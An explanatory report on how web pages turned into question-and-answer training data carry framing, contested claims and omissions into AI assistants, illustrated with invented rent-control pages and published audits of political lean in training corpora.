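# Whose viewpoints enter an AI assistant when its training answers are built from web text

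## How a web page's viewpoint can end up in an assistant's answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs trained to produce text, and most of their training text comes from the web. Some of it is raw pages, and some is worked examples, each a question with an answer for the model to imitate. Developers often make these examples by taking a passage from a web page and putting a question in front of it. People write web pages to inform, sell or campaign, and their choice of words, disputed claims and sense of what matters enter the training text along with the facts. An assistant may then repeat them to someone who has never seen the page and doesn't know who wrote it.

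### The training stages

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, 85.3% of the three trillion tokens in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, come from Common Crawl. The resulting base model has most of the knowledge of the world it will ever have, but it does not yet act as an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as if completing a list on a web page. Barolo also notes that patterns common in the training text become common in the output, while rare ones stay rare.

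Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The model receives an instruction and an example answer, and training makes the words of that answer more probable. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) write the quantity to be minimised as the average of −log p(answer | instruction) over all the examples. This expression doesn't take into account whether the answer is true or who first said it, so the model is trained to predict a loaded adjective in the same way as a date or a name.

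In the next stage, preference optimisation, each instruction comes with two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Web text can enter at this stage too. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, one of the preference datasets that Banerjee and colleagues used, derives from existing Reddit data. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that score well. The recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, ends with this stage.

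Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects the models trained on it, used roughly 4 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, a small fraction of one per cent of a corpus the size of Dolma.

### Why developers take the answers from web pages

Developers pay people to write some example answers, but this is slow and expensive. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that one human-labelled preference example costs about $1.30, compared with one to two cents for one that models generate and label themselves. A careful written answer to a hard question presumably costs more than a preference label, which only requires choosing between two existing answers. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates that, for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, paying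 people to write the training data from scratch would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself.

A developer can also have a stronger model write the answers, which is cheap. But in *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) cite earlier findings that this mostly teaches the new model to mimic the stronger one superficially. They prefer answers grounded in human-written documents.

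The web is a third source of training answers. It already contains decent answers to most questions, but the questions are missing. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model treat web passages as answers and write an instruction for each. They started with 3,200 human-written examples and took 502,000 candidate answers from a web corpus. Patel and colleagues have since used a related method to produce more than a billion instruction-answer pairs, enough to pretrain a model on these pairs alone. At least 80% of the text in the answers comes directly from the source documents.

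That last figure matters because the more faithfully an answer copies its page, the less a model can invent and the more of the page's slant survives. Paying people to write the answers would not remove the problem, since paid writers have views too. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists among the limits of fine-tuning on human-labelled data that the labellers are not representative and that the data is almost entirely English. But a developer can at least give paid writers instructions about balance, which is not possible with web pages already written for other readers.

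### Three pages about rent control

Suppose people in a city are arguing about rent control, a legal limit on rents or rent increases. A tenants' group, a landlords' association and a team of academics each publish a page about it, and an AI developer's software turns each page into one question-and-answer pair. The pages and pairs below are invented.

| Publisher | Text on the page | Question in the pair | Answer in the pair |
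|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants' group | Rent control keeps families where they belong. Without it, landlords drive out the nurses and teachers who hold a neighbourhood together. | How does rent control help a neighbourhood? | Rent control keeps families where they belong. Without it, landlords drive out the nurses and teachers who hold a neighbourhood together. |
| Landlords' association | The association says that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. Owners who cannot earn a market return sell up or stop making repairs. | How does rent control affect the supply of housing? | Rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. Owners who cannot earn a market return sell up or stop making repairs. |
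| Academic review | Most of the studies we reviewed find that tenants in controlled flats move less often. Several find that owners take flats off the rental market, though estimates vary widely between cities. | What are the effects of rent control? | Tenants in controlled flats move less often. Owners take flats off the rental market, though estimates vary widely between cities. |

The answer built from the landlords' page leaves out four words, "The association says that". Those words made the sentence a report of an interested party's view, which is true as long as the association holds that view. The shortened sentence is a claim about housing, which may be true, false or true only in some cities. Checking that the original sentence is accurate does not establish whether this new claim is true.

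Attribution, the words that tell the reader who holds a view, gets lost in this way for innocent reasons. An assistant that began its answers with "the association says" or "our members find" would sound odd, so there is reason for software that tidies passages into answers to cut such phrases. A rule about copying does not prevent this, because every word of the landlords' answer appears on the landlords' page, and the pair would pass Patel and colleagues' 80% test with a perfect score.

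The sentence on the tenants' page had no attribution and needed none, because the group's name and logo were at the top of the screen. Li and colleagues cut pages into the stretches of text that follow a heading, which usually leaves out the name of the site. They added the line "Answer with knowledge from web search" to each web-derived example to distinguish it from the human-written ones, but this shows only that the text came from the web, not that it came from a tenants' group.

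The academic answer also loses information, though it looks the most respectable of the three. It omits "most of the studies" and "several find", so readers can no longer tell a nearly uniform finding from one that only some studies report.

### Four ways a viewpoint travels

A web page's viewpoint can reach users without the assistant offering an opinion. In an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Requests to be told whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%. People more often asked for information such as a candidate's position on an issue. If a viewpoint reaches users, it is therefore likely to be in an explanation, and it can get there by four routes.

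Framing is the choice of words, emphasis and causes through which a text presents an issue. The tenants' group writes that landlords "drive out" nurses and teachers, while the landlords' association would write that rents "return to market levels". Both phrases can describe the same street in the same year. Real training corpora contain plenty of framing. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) grouped political documents from training sets by topic and had a model summarise the left-leaning and right-leaning ones separately. On climate, the right-leaning documents emphasised economic stability and sovereignty, while the left-leaning ones emphasised urgency and scientific authority.

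A contested claim is a statement that informed people or reliable sources dispute. It becomes a problem when a text states it as fact. The table's example is "Rent control reduces the supply of rental housing." A user who reads that sentence in an answer can't tell from it that the estimates in the academic review varied widely. This is the easiest of the four routes to catch, because there is a specific sentence to check.

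Value assumptions, which are unstated judgements about what counts as a cost, a harm or a success, are harder to see. A page that calls a city's rent control a success because fewer tenants moved house assumes that the goal is for tenants to stay put. Someone who wanted more housing might instead judge the same law by the number of new flats. The academic review has value assumptions too, because it covers what researchers have measured. An answer drawn from it will treat moves and vacancies as the effects that matter and leave out others, such as whether tenants felt able to complain about damp.

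A viewpoint can also enter through omission, even when every sentence is accurate. The tenants' page, for example, does not mention people who are looking for a flat in the city and cannot find one. A reader can detect this only by comparing the pair with other pages on the subject or by already knowing the debate. A whole dataset can have omissions too. If the landlords' association blocks the software that collects web pages and the tenants' group does not, the dataset will contain only the tenants' side of the argument, even though nobody chose that.

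The question, like the answer, can carry a viewpoint. "How does rent control help a neighbourhood?" assumes that rent control helps. The model wrote the question this way because its task was to write an instruction that the passage would answer, and the passage was about benefits.

### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about bias in assistants often mix up three questions: whose views are in the data, whose views the assistant expresses, and whose views it should express.

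Researchers can answer the question about the data by examining documents. For rent control, they would collect every pair on the subject and record whether it is for, against or neutral. The result describes only the dataset. If the tenants' side has three pairs for every one from the landlords, the assistant will not necessarily favour tenants. The base model may already tend towards another view, preference optimisation may shift the answers back, or the pairs may be too few to make any difference.

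Finding out what the assistant expresses requires asking it many times, in many wordings, and recording the stance of each answer. The results can surprise its own makers. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes its published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with those rules. Ceron and colleagues classify the documents first, test the models separately, and only then compare how closely the two match.

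Developers have to decide what an assistant ought to express, because counting viewpoints can't settle it, and they have begun to publish their decisions. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and generally not volunteer political opinions. OpenAI makes objectivity a default and says that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. Neither company claims to have no viewpoint, and Anthropic says its aims for the model's ethics are "not fully neutral" across ethical and philosophical positions.

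Both companies also let their customers change the default within limits. A tenants' union could set up an assistant that argues for rent control, and that could be proper under either company's rules, so a one-sided answer is not a fault in itself. OpenAI wants any departure from objectivity to follow from an explicit instruction, so that people can see it. A slant that came from the training data does not meet that requirement, because no one asked for it and often no one knows it is there.

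### Slanted compared with what?

Calling a text or a model slanted means claiming that it departs from a baseline, the distribution of views that the critic treats as proper. People often leave this baseline unstated, and then two critics can look at the same figures and accuse the same dataset of opposite faults.

Suppose a dataset holds 100 pairs that take a side on rent control, 60 in favour and 40 against. Compared with an even split, it leans ten points towards tenants. If a poll found that 70% of the city's residents support rent control, the dataset would lean ten points towards landlords compared with the residents. If a survey found that only 20% of housing economists support it, the dataset would lean forty points towards tenants compared with the economists. Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule uses another baseline, the significant views in reliable sources, each in proportion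 to its prominence there.

The right baseline depends partly on the kind of statement. Whether rent control shrinks the supply of flats is an empirical question, so the judgement of people who have studied it deserves more weight than majority opinion. But economists are not specially qualified to decide how much a family's stability is worth compared with a newcomer's chance of finding a home. A page about rent control usually contains both kinds of statement, sometimes in one sentence, so a single baseline will be wrong for part of the page.

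Calling a text "neutral" does not solve this problem. To test the software that sorted their documents, Ceron and colleagues used American news articles that human annotators had rated from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), and they counted scores between 3.5 and 4.5 as neutral. The middle of the scale reflects the judgment of those annotators, who were reading the most visited American news outlets of 2019. Annotators in Sweden or Texas might have put it elsewhere. The researchers also point out that centrism is itself an ideology and that texts that pass for neutral often are not completely neutral.

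## Turning web pages into questions and answers, step by step

Developers who turn web pages into training examples make four choices: which pages to use, what question to pair with each passage, which pairs to keep, and whether the answer still shows its source. They usually make these choices to get helpful answers, but the choices also determine whose views enter the dataset. Li and colleagues established the basic method, instruction backtranslation, in 2023, and later methods keep its outline but change one or more steps.

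### Instruction backtranslation

The name comes from machine translation, where developers take well-written sentences in one language and have a model guess the foreign sentences behind them. Li and colleagues applied the idea to web passages and the questions behind them, in five steps:

1. They took 3,200 question-and-answer pairs in English from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, using only answers that human raters had ranked highest.
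2. They cut pages from ClueWeb, a research collection of web pages, into passages that each followed a heading, and sampled 502,000 of them.
3. They trained a "backward" model on the 3,200 pairs in reverse, so that it learned p(instruction | answer), the probability of a question given its answer. This model wrote a question for every passage.
4. They trained a second model on the same 3,200 pairs in the usual direction and had it score each new pair from 1 to 5.
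5. They trained an improved model on the best-scoring pairs together with the original 3,200, and had it score all the candidates again. After this second round they kept 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the passages.

The choice of pages already favours some publishers. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ClueWeb as holding only the most popular pages from search results, such as Wikipedia and well-known news sites. Li and colleagues took passages from these pages and dropped any that were shorter than 600 characters or longer than 3,000, or whose headings were empty or contained words such as "forum" or "advertisement". These rules remove a lot of junk, but they also favour publishers who write in tidy sections under descriptive headings. Text from a campaign group with a web designer is therefore more likely to be kept than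 an argument in a forum thread, whichever side each is on.

The backward model then wrote a question to which the passage "would be a great answer". That instruction presupposes that the passage is good. In one published example, the passage was sales text from Inclusive Sports Coaching, a business that coaches people with disabilities, and it recommended the company's own programme of 8 or 12 sessions. To make the passage fit, the model invented a user who owned the business and wanted material to hand to parents. Inventing this user was useful, because the question shows the assistant that the text gives the business's viewpoint. If the model had written "What should a sports programme for people with disabilities include?", the same sales text would have been presented as general advice.

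### What the scoring model rewards

Scoring was essential. When Li and colleagues trained a model on unscored pairs, adding more pairs did not make it better at following instructions. The scoring model's preferences therefore shape the dataset as much as the choice of pages does.

The scoring prompt describes what makes an answer a good example of how an AI assistant should respond. The lowest score is for answers that are incomplete, vague, off-topic or "controversial", and for promotional text and personal experience taken from blogs. A 3 is for a helpful answer that still looks like an excerpt from a web page, for instance because it contains someone's opinion. An answer that gets a 4 or 5 must read as if an assistant wrote it, and a 5 also requires expert knowledge and good writing.

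These rules remove some slanted text, including most first-person advocacy, but they mainly penalise the voice in which a text is written. "The association says that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing" looks like an excerpt from a web page, so it would probably get a 3. Without its first four words, the sentence sounds like an assistant and could get a 4 or 5. The prompt therefore favours partisan claims in an impersonal expert tone over claims that show who is making them.

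"Controversial" is the only word in the prompt that bears directly on viewpoint, and it isn't defined. A scoring model might apply it to both sides of a dispute or only to the side that appears less often in its training data. Applying it evenly would still remove disputes from the dataset, so the assistant's answers on them would depend on the base model and other training.

The scoring was also inaccurate. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged 20% of them to be high quality. Of the pairs that the first scoring model selected, the researcher had judged 44% to be high quality, and the model found only 9% of all the high-quality pairs. In the second round these figures rose to 52% and 44%. GPT-4, tested for comparison, reached 88% and 92%. Training on the imperfect selection still improved the assistant, so a developer has little reason to worry about the errors. They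 matter more for viewpoints, because about half of the selected pairs fell short of the human standard and were chosen because of the model's habits. Random errors would not shift the mix of viewpoints, but Li and colleagues did not report whether the errors favoured particular topics or publishers.

### The tag on web answers

Li and colleagues tagged the web-derived examples as web search and each human-written one with the line "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant". To test whether the tags helped, they measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A model trained without tags won 60.0% of the time. A model trained with them won 62.7% of the time when it then received either the assistant tag or no tag, and 66.5% when it received both tags. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so even the largest gap is only suggestive.

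The comparison covers only helpfulness, so it doesn't show whether a model learns to express web opinions only when the web tag is present. If it does, a developer could keep those opinions out of answers on disputed subjects by omitting the tag. On 30 sensitive prompts, the assistant tag tended to produce safer answers, which hints that tags affect content as well as style.

Li and colleagues also checked for bias, because they expected that web text might amplify it. They used CrowS-Pairs, a test of whether a model recognises biased statements about groups of people in nine categories, such as religion, age and disability. The finished model's average accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 50.0% for the base model, though on gender it fell from 50.0% to 45.4%. The researchers warn that recognising bias doesn't make a model less likely to produce it. The check also can't isolate what the web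 answers contributed, because it compares the finished model with the base model and not with one trained on the 3,200 human-written pairs alone. And it covers stereotypes, not positions on issues such as rent control or trade.

### Rewriting the answer

Nguyen and colleagues used the Common Crawl part of Dolma because ClueWeb costs money and needs special rules to extract the text. They kept only the documents with the best perplexity scores. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so this choice favours pages in conventional prose. They generated questions and scores much as before, and 13.6% of the pairs scored 5. Then, in a new step, Llama 2 70B Chat, a model already trained as an assistant, rewrote each answer.

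The model's instructions for rewriting were to stay close to the original, copy where possible and try not to add new facts, but also to make the answer direct and engaging, reflect expert knowledge and sound like an AI assistant. A model can't always follow both sets of instructions. They did not include neutral wording, which other researchers have tested as a separate task.

Rewriting improved the trained assistant more than filtering did. With 51,200 pairs, the win rate against text-davinci-003 was 87.4% after filtering alone, 90.5% after rewriting alone and 91.7% after both. Skipping the filter yields about seven times as many pairs, so a developer who is short of data might well treat it as optional. The extra pairs would include the advertisements and opinion pieces that the filter was meant to catch, rewritten to sound like expert answers.

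Two of the published examples show what happens to attribution. The first starts from an article about light rail in Santa Clara County, California, for which the backward model wrote the question "Why doesn't anybody ride the train in San Jose?" According to the article, fewer than 1% of residents ride it, so the question exaggerates an already harsh claim. The rewritten answer credits the ridership and cost figures to Mike Rosenberg of the Mercury News, as the article did. But it turns someone's memory of a slow ride downtown in 1990 into a plain statement that the trains move slowly there. It also blames a lack of investment in public transport by the tech industry. In the part of the article that the paper prints, tech companies run private buses for their staff, but nobody blames them for the empty trains. This pair scored 3, so the filter would have removed it.

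The second example scored 5. The original was a single sentence from Apple announcing that it had bought Shazam, a music app. The rewrite is an eight-paragraph press release that calls Shazam "a game-changer" and quotes the chief executives of both companies, though neither quotation appears in the original. The rewriting model made up these attributions, which is arguably worse than losing real ones, because readers have more reason to trust a claim with a name attached.

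Some of what the model adds comes from the text it was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues compared the wording of different sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means indistinguishable. Compared with the answers Llama gave to the same questions without seeing any page, web passages scored 0.03 and rewritten passages scored 0.34. The scale doesn't measure opinions, but if a rewritten dataset leans one way, the lean could come from the rewriting model as well as the pages.

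### Starting from questions people really asked

In the methods so far, the passage determines the question. In FineInstructions, Patel and colleagues started with questions instead. They collected about 21.5 million real queries from forums, search engines, chat logs and existing datasets, and used a small model to turn them into about 18 million templates by replacing the specific parts with blanks. One template is "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?" For each page, software then looked for templates that the page had enough information to fill in and answer.

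A second small model filled in the template and assembled the answer. At least 80% of each answer had to be copied text. To copy a passage, the model wrote only its first and last few words between markers, and software pasted in the rest. An off-the-shelf scoring model then rated each pair from 1, for an irrelevant answer, to 5, for one that addresses the question with nothing extraneous, vague or repetitive. Pairs that scored 4 or more stayed in the dataset. The scoring also caught badly filled templates and answers that the page did not support. The scale did not measure balance, and if a question is about benefits, a sentence about drawbacks might even count as extraneous.

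Using questions that people have really asked reduces the problem of leading questions. People do ask "What are the effects of rent control?", which is fairer than "How does rent control help a neighbourhood?" But the tenants' page can answer the fairer question too, since it describes some effects. That pair is more misleading than the one with the leading question, because it teaches the model that a list of benefits is a complete account of the effects, rather than just teaching it to talk about benefits when someone asks about them.

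One published pair comes from an email discussion among people with diabetes. A participant called Spot wrote that diabetes often comes with severe gum disease and a dry mouth, which lead to tooth decay. Jill replied that this was nothing new, and that a full examination had found no sign of gum disease. The question in the pair is "what effects does diabetes have?" and the answer is Spot's sentence, copied nearly word for word, including a spelling mistake. The pair leaves out Spot's name and Jill's reply. The medical claim is reasonable, but none of the steps depended on that, so a false remark in the same style would match the same template and be copied just as closely.

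### Inventing the person who asks

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, had a model read a page, imagine someone who might ask an assistant about it, give that person a motive, and then write the question as that person. The pages came mainly from FineWeb, a large filtered corpus of web text, with some extra material on mathematics and code. The resulting dataset, SynthQuestions, contains a million questions.

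A published example begins with a scientific abstract about a genetic test for thyroid cancer. The imagined user, a medical researcher who has read about the limits of existing tests, asks how to design a new test that overcomes the weaknesses of the current one, "which has a high false negative rate". That claim comes from the page's case for its own method, but it is now a premise of the question, so whoever answers will probably start from it.

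The page shapes only the question here. A model, apparently Llama 3 70B Instruct, which the researchers call their data generator, writes the answer. A page's slant can therefore enter through the question's premise or the user imagined to be asking it. A model might imagine an investor worried about returns when given the landlords' page, and a family facing a rent increase when given the tenants' page. The mix of imagined users would then reflect the mix of pages.

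Zhu and colleagues call their approach "attributed grounding", meaning that each question traces back to a document, a user and a motive. The term could mislead someone checking a dataset for attribution, because the question doesn't have to mention who wrote the document.

A model scores each question, giving one point for each of seven properties: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A loaded question can have all seven. The researchers discarded questions with fewer than three points, but this removed less than 1% of them, as 84% had six or seven. Most of the selection came afterwards, when they grouped the questions by topic and kept the highest-scoring ones in each group. Grouping keeps minor topics from disappearing but doesn't protect a minority view within a topic, because questions for and against rent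 control would presumably land in the same group and be ranked against each other on difficulty.

### Questions and answers in pretraining

Developers also use this kind of text in pretraining, where the volumes are much larger. According to the technical report *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025), the pretraining data of K2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, includes roughly 950 billion words of question-and-answer pairs. A small model, Mistral 7B Instruct, generated them from documents in the same collection that supplied K2's ordinary web text. A claim on a web page can therefore reach K2 twice, once in the page and once in an answer. The team has released the data, so outsiders can count such cases.

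*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares many ways of rephrasing web pages for pretraining. The best results came from turning pages into tables, maths problems, frequently asked questions, and step-by-step tutorials. The researchers used these four formats to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. Their tests covered knowledge, reading comprehension, reasoning, mathematics and similar skills, so distorting viewpoints would not have lowered a format's score.

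Each format affects the content differently. The prompt for frequently asked questions requires a self-contained document, which discourages phrases like "this association believes". A table has little room for "several studies find, though estimates vary widely". One of the older prompts in the comparison, from the Nemotron-CC dataset, has a model paraphrase pages in the formal English of Wikipedia. A campaign page would then read like an encyclopedia article without having had to meet Wikipedia's rules on sources.

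Niklaus and colleagues did not filter for or against any topic, and they say that the content of their source data follows the distribution of FineWeb, so FineWeb's balance of views should largely carry over. They also found that pages rated poorly by a quality filter can be useful once rephrased. A model trained half on rephrased low-quality pages and half on original high-quality ones scored 12.99 on their combined benchmark, compared with 11.82 for a model trained only on high-quality pages. This gives developers a reason to use pages they would once have discarded. Doing so may widen the range of viewpoints, but it may also increase the number of unreliable claims that look like textbook material.

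### How small preferences add up

A pipeline can change the balance of views a good deal even if no single step looks unfair. In an invented example, a developer collects 1,000 pages on a disputed question, 600 presenting view A and 400 presenting view B. View A comes mostly from organisations with well-organised websites, and view B mostly from blogs and forums. Extraction yields one usable passage from half of the A pages and 40% of the B pages. The scoring model then keeps 10% of the A passages and 7.5% of the B passages.

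| Stage | View A | View B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages collected | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Passages extracted | 300 | 160 | 65% |
| Pairs kept after scoring | 30 | 12 | 71% |

The ratio of A to B starts at 600 to 400, or 1.5, and each step multiplies it by A's survival rate divided by B's. That factor is 50/40 = 1.25 for extraction and 10/7.5 = 1.33 for scoring. The final ratio is therefore 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.33 = 2.5, or five A pairs for every two B pairs. Strictness alone doesn't change the ratio, so a scoring model that threw out 99% of both sides would leave it the same. Steps can also cancel out if one favours A and the next favours B.

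With so few pairs left, the developer could not be sure that the scoring model preferred A. If the model had picked 42 of the 460 passages at random, A's share would typically have been within about 7 points of 65%, a range that includes the observed 71%. With a hundred times as many pages and the same rates, chance would typically shift A's share by less than 1 point, so a 6-point shift would be very hard to attribute to chance. Developers should count views before and after each step, on samples large enough to show a difference.

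FineInstructions is a real example of such a shift, though the shift is in the sources of its questions rather than their viewpoints. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied about half of the queries that Patel and colleagues collected, but its templates account for at most 1% of the final instructions. GooAQ, a set of questions from a search engine, supplied about 14% of the queries and accounts for about half of the instructions. The mix changed as the researchers matched templates to web pages and sampled them to resemble the complexity of real chatbot queries, though they did not set out to favour search-engine questions.

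### Why a perfectly grounded answer can still be one-sided

An answer is grounded if its page supports everything in it. Grounding protects against the sort of invention that produced the Apple quotations, but it only concerns how an answer relates to one page. The answers built from the tenants' page and the landlords' page are both fully grounded, and a scoring model that checks grounding and relevance could give both a 5, even though anyone who sees only one of them gets half of the argument.

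These pipelines show the scoring model one question-and-answer pair at a time, so it can't check the pair against other pages for omissions. Adding the word "balanced" to its instructions would help only to the extent that its own training covered the dispute fairly, which is in doubt.

A strict grounding rule can even hinder balance. If the model writing the answer adds that economists disagree about the size of the effect, and the page doesn't mention this, the addition is ungrounded and the pair may be discarded. A rule like the one in FineInstructions still allows attribution, because the model may write up to 20 words of its own in a 100-word answer, and "According to a landlords' association" uses five.

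## Measuring whose views a web corpus contains

A question-and-answer dataset starts with the mix of views in its source pages, and there are too many pages for anyone to measure that mix by reading them. Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of the open model Olmo 3, takes up about four terabytes. An auditor therefore draws a random sample, has a language model classify the documents by political leaning or by stance on particular issues, and uses the sample's proportions to estimate those of the whole corpus. People label some documents by hand so the auditor can count the model's mistakes. If the corpus includes web addresses, the auditor can also count how many documents come from publishers whose political leaning is known.

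### Left and right in six training sets

Ceron and colleagues audited the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They picked models whose training data overlap as little as possible, so that one shared source could not explain a slant in all of them. They used four pretraining sets and, for Olmo 3 only, the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. After removing code, mathematics and non-English text, they had between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each set.

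Two open language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider partisan wording ("death tax" or "estate tax"), the policies the document supports, and whether it presents only one side. The neutral label covers both non-political documents and political documents with no clear lean.

| Training set | Use | Documents | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
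|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of pretraining, Olmo 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Preference optimisation, Olmo 3 | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

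Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every set. The two post-training sets have the least political content but the strongest left lean. When the researchers grouped the partisan documents by topic, the typical words of some common topics in the fine-tuning data included "assistant", "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful". Those documents may be answers written for an assistant about how to treat people, which a classifier could easily read as left-leaning. The slant in the post-training sets may therefore not come mainly from campaign pages.

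In Dolma 3, left-leaning and right-leaning documents shared 16 of their 20 most frequent topics, so they differ largely in how they frame the same subjects, as with the climate documents described earlier. Each side's other four topics included gay rights and gender equality on the left, and business and markets, tax bills in the Senate, and Christian faith on the right.

### When mistakes look like a slant

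About 94% of the Dolma 3 sample is neutral, so even a small error rate on neutral documents produces many false results. In an invented example, a corpus of 100,000 documents contains 2,000 from the left and 2,000 from the right. The classifier recognises 66% of the documents on each side and never confuses one side with the other. It also mislabels 1% of the neutral documents as left and 0.4% as right.

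| True leaning | Documents | Labelled left | Labelled right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,000 | 1,320 | 0 |
| Right | 2,000 | 0 | 1,320 |
| Neutral | 96,000 | 960 | 384 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,280 | 1,704 |

The audit reports 2,280 left-leaning documents and 1,704 right-leaning ones, a ratio of 1.34, although the corpus contains equal numbers of each. A larger sample would not correct this, because the errors would occur in the same proportions.

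Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,923 news articles that annotators had rated by hand. It found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left or right. The two models it combines mislabelled only 10% and 9% of the neutral articles on their own, but the classifier counted a document as partisan if one model called it neutral and the other called it left or right. The researchers preferred to include too many documents because a later step, which looks at stances, could remove the false positives. The ratios in the first table were calculated before that step.

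When a classifier labels neutral documents as left or right, how those errors divide between the two sides matters more than how many there are. In a version of the study from early 2026, the classifier labelled 14.1% of neutral news articles left and 5.5% right, or 2.6 to 1. Such errors can make a balanced corpus look slanted, but the reported ratio can't exceed the ratio of the errors, because the correctly labelled documents bring it closer to even. Errors of 2.6 to 1 could therefore account for all four pretraining ratios in the table, but not for the ratios of 6.28 and 4.46 in the post-training sets. The newest classifier labels fewer neutral articles left or right, 14% compared with nearly 20%, but the remaining errors may still be unevenly divided.

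The classifier's error rates on news articles don't carry over directly to the web. It gave a leaning to only 6% of all Dolma 3 documents, so it can't have mislabelled 14% of the neutral ones. Most web documents contain little political content to misclassify. The largest topics among 30,000 documents labelled neutral were casual conversation, Python exercises and arithmetic. But a small error could still explain why more documents were labelled left than right. The left share of Dolma 3 exceeds the right share by 1.67 percentage points, and the classifier would produce that whole gap if it mislabelled neutral documents as left about 1.8 percentage points more often than as right.

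The classifier's other weakness has the opposite effect. It misses more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so it understates the left. Correcting for this alone, using the rates from the news test, would raise Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to 2.25. The measured direction of the slant in the pretraining sets is therefore probably right, but the size of the slant is uncertain.

The researchers also tested the classifier on documents from Dolma itself, where it recognised 81% of the 81 left-leaning documents and 89% of the 64 right-leaning ones. The test included no neutral documents, so it could not measure false alarms, which are neutral documents labelled left or right. An auditor can measure these by having people read just a few hundred of the documents that the classifier labelled left or right and count those that are neither.

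### Counting by news outlet

A second estimate is based on who published each document. Ceron and colleagues matched web addresses to the 94 most visited American news outlets of 2019. They classified 74 of these outlets as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of the matched documents in Dolma 3, 85.9% in RefinedWeb and 79.9% in Dolmino 3.

These shares look more extreme than the classifier's results, but 79% of the outlets on the list lean left. An earlier version of the study corrected for this by giving more weight to documents from right-leaning outlets, and it reported left shares of 59% to 65%. Applying the same correction to the newest figures gives about 60% for Dolma 3, 62% for RefinedWeb and 52% for Dolmino 3. This means the average left-leaning outlet supplied about 1.5 times as many documents to Dolma 3 as the average right-leaning one, and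 nearly the same number to Dolmino 3.

A model trains on the uncorrected text, so the 84.6% describes the news from these outlets in its training data. The corrected 60% indicates how far the corpus favours left-leaning outlets over right-leaning ones after adjusting for the number of each. A developer who wants to know whether a crawler or a filter has added a slant needs the corrected figure.

This check depends on the classifier, because the researchers limited it to documents the classifier had already labeled left or right. It also covers only about 1.3% of Dolma 3. The outlet labels are rough too. An outlet counts as left-leaning if it has more left-leaning than right-leaning articles, regardless of how many are neutral, so one with 90 neutral articles, six left-leaning and four right-leaning counts as left-leaning. Commercial ratings have a similar weakness. Haider et al. (2026) point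 out that services such as AllSides and NewsGuard give each publisher a fixed rating, which is a poor guide to any particular article.

The researchers could not run the check on The Pile or either post-training set, because none of them includes source addresses. Dataset builders can avoid this problem by storing each page's address with the pair made from it.

### From leanings to positions

A single left-right ratio doesn't show which issues a corpus is slanted on. Ceron and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies. For each policy they calculated

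stance = (S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. The result runs from −1, if all are opposed, to 1, if all are in support.

In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a stance of 0.59. On restricting migration, 234 were in favor and 280 against, a nearly even split with a stance of −0.09. On free markets and deregulation, 397 were in favor and 1,153 against, for a stance of −0.49. A developer who saw only RefinedWeb's overall ratio of 2.27 might work as hard to balance migration pages as environmental ones, where the imbalance is far greater.

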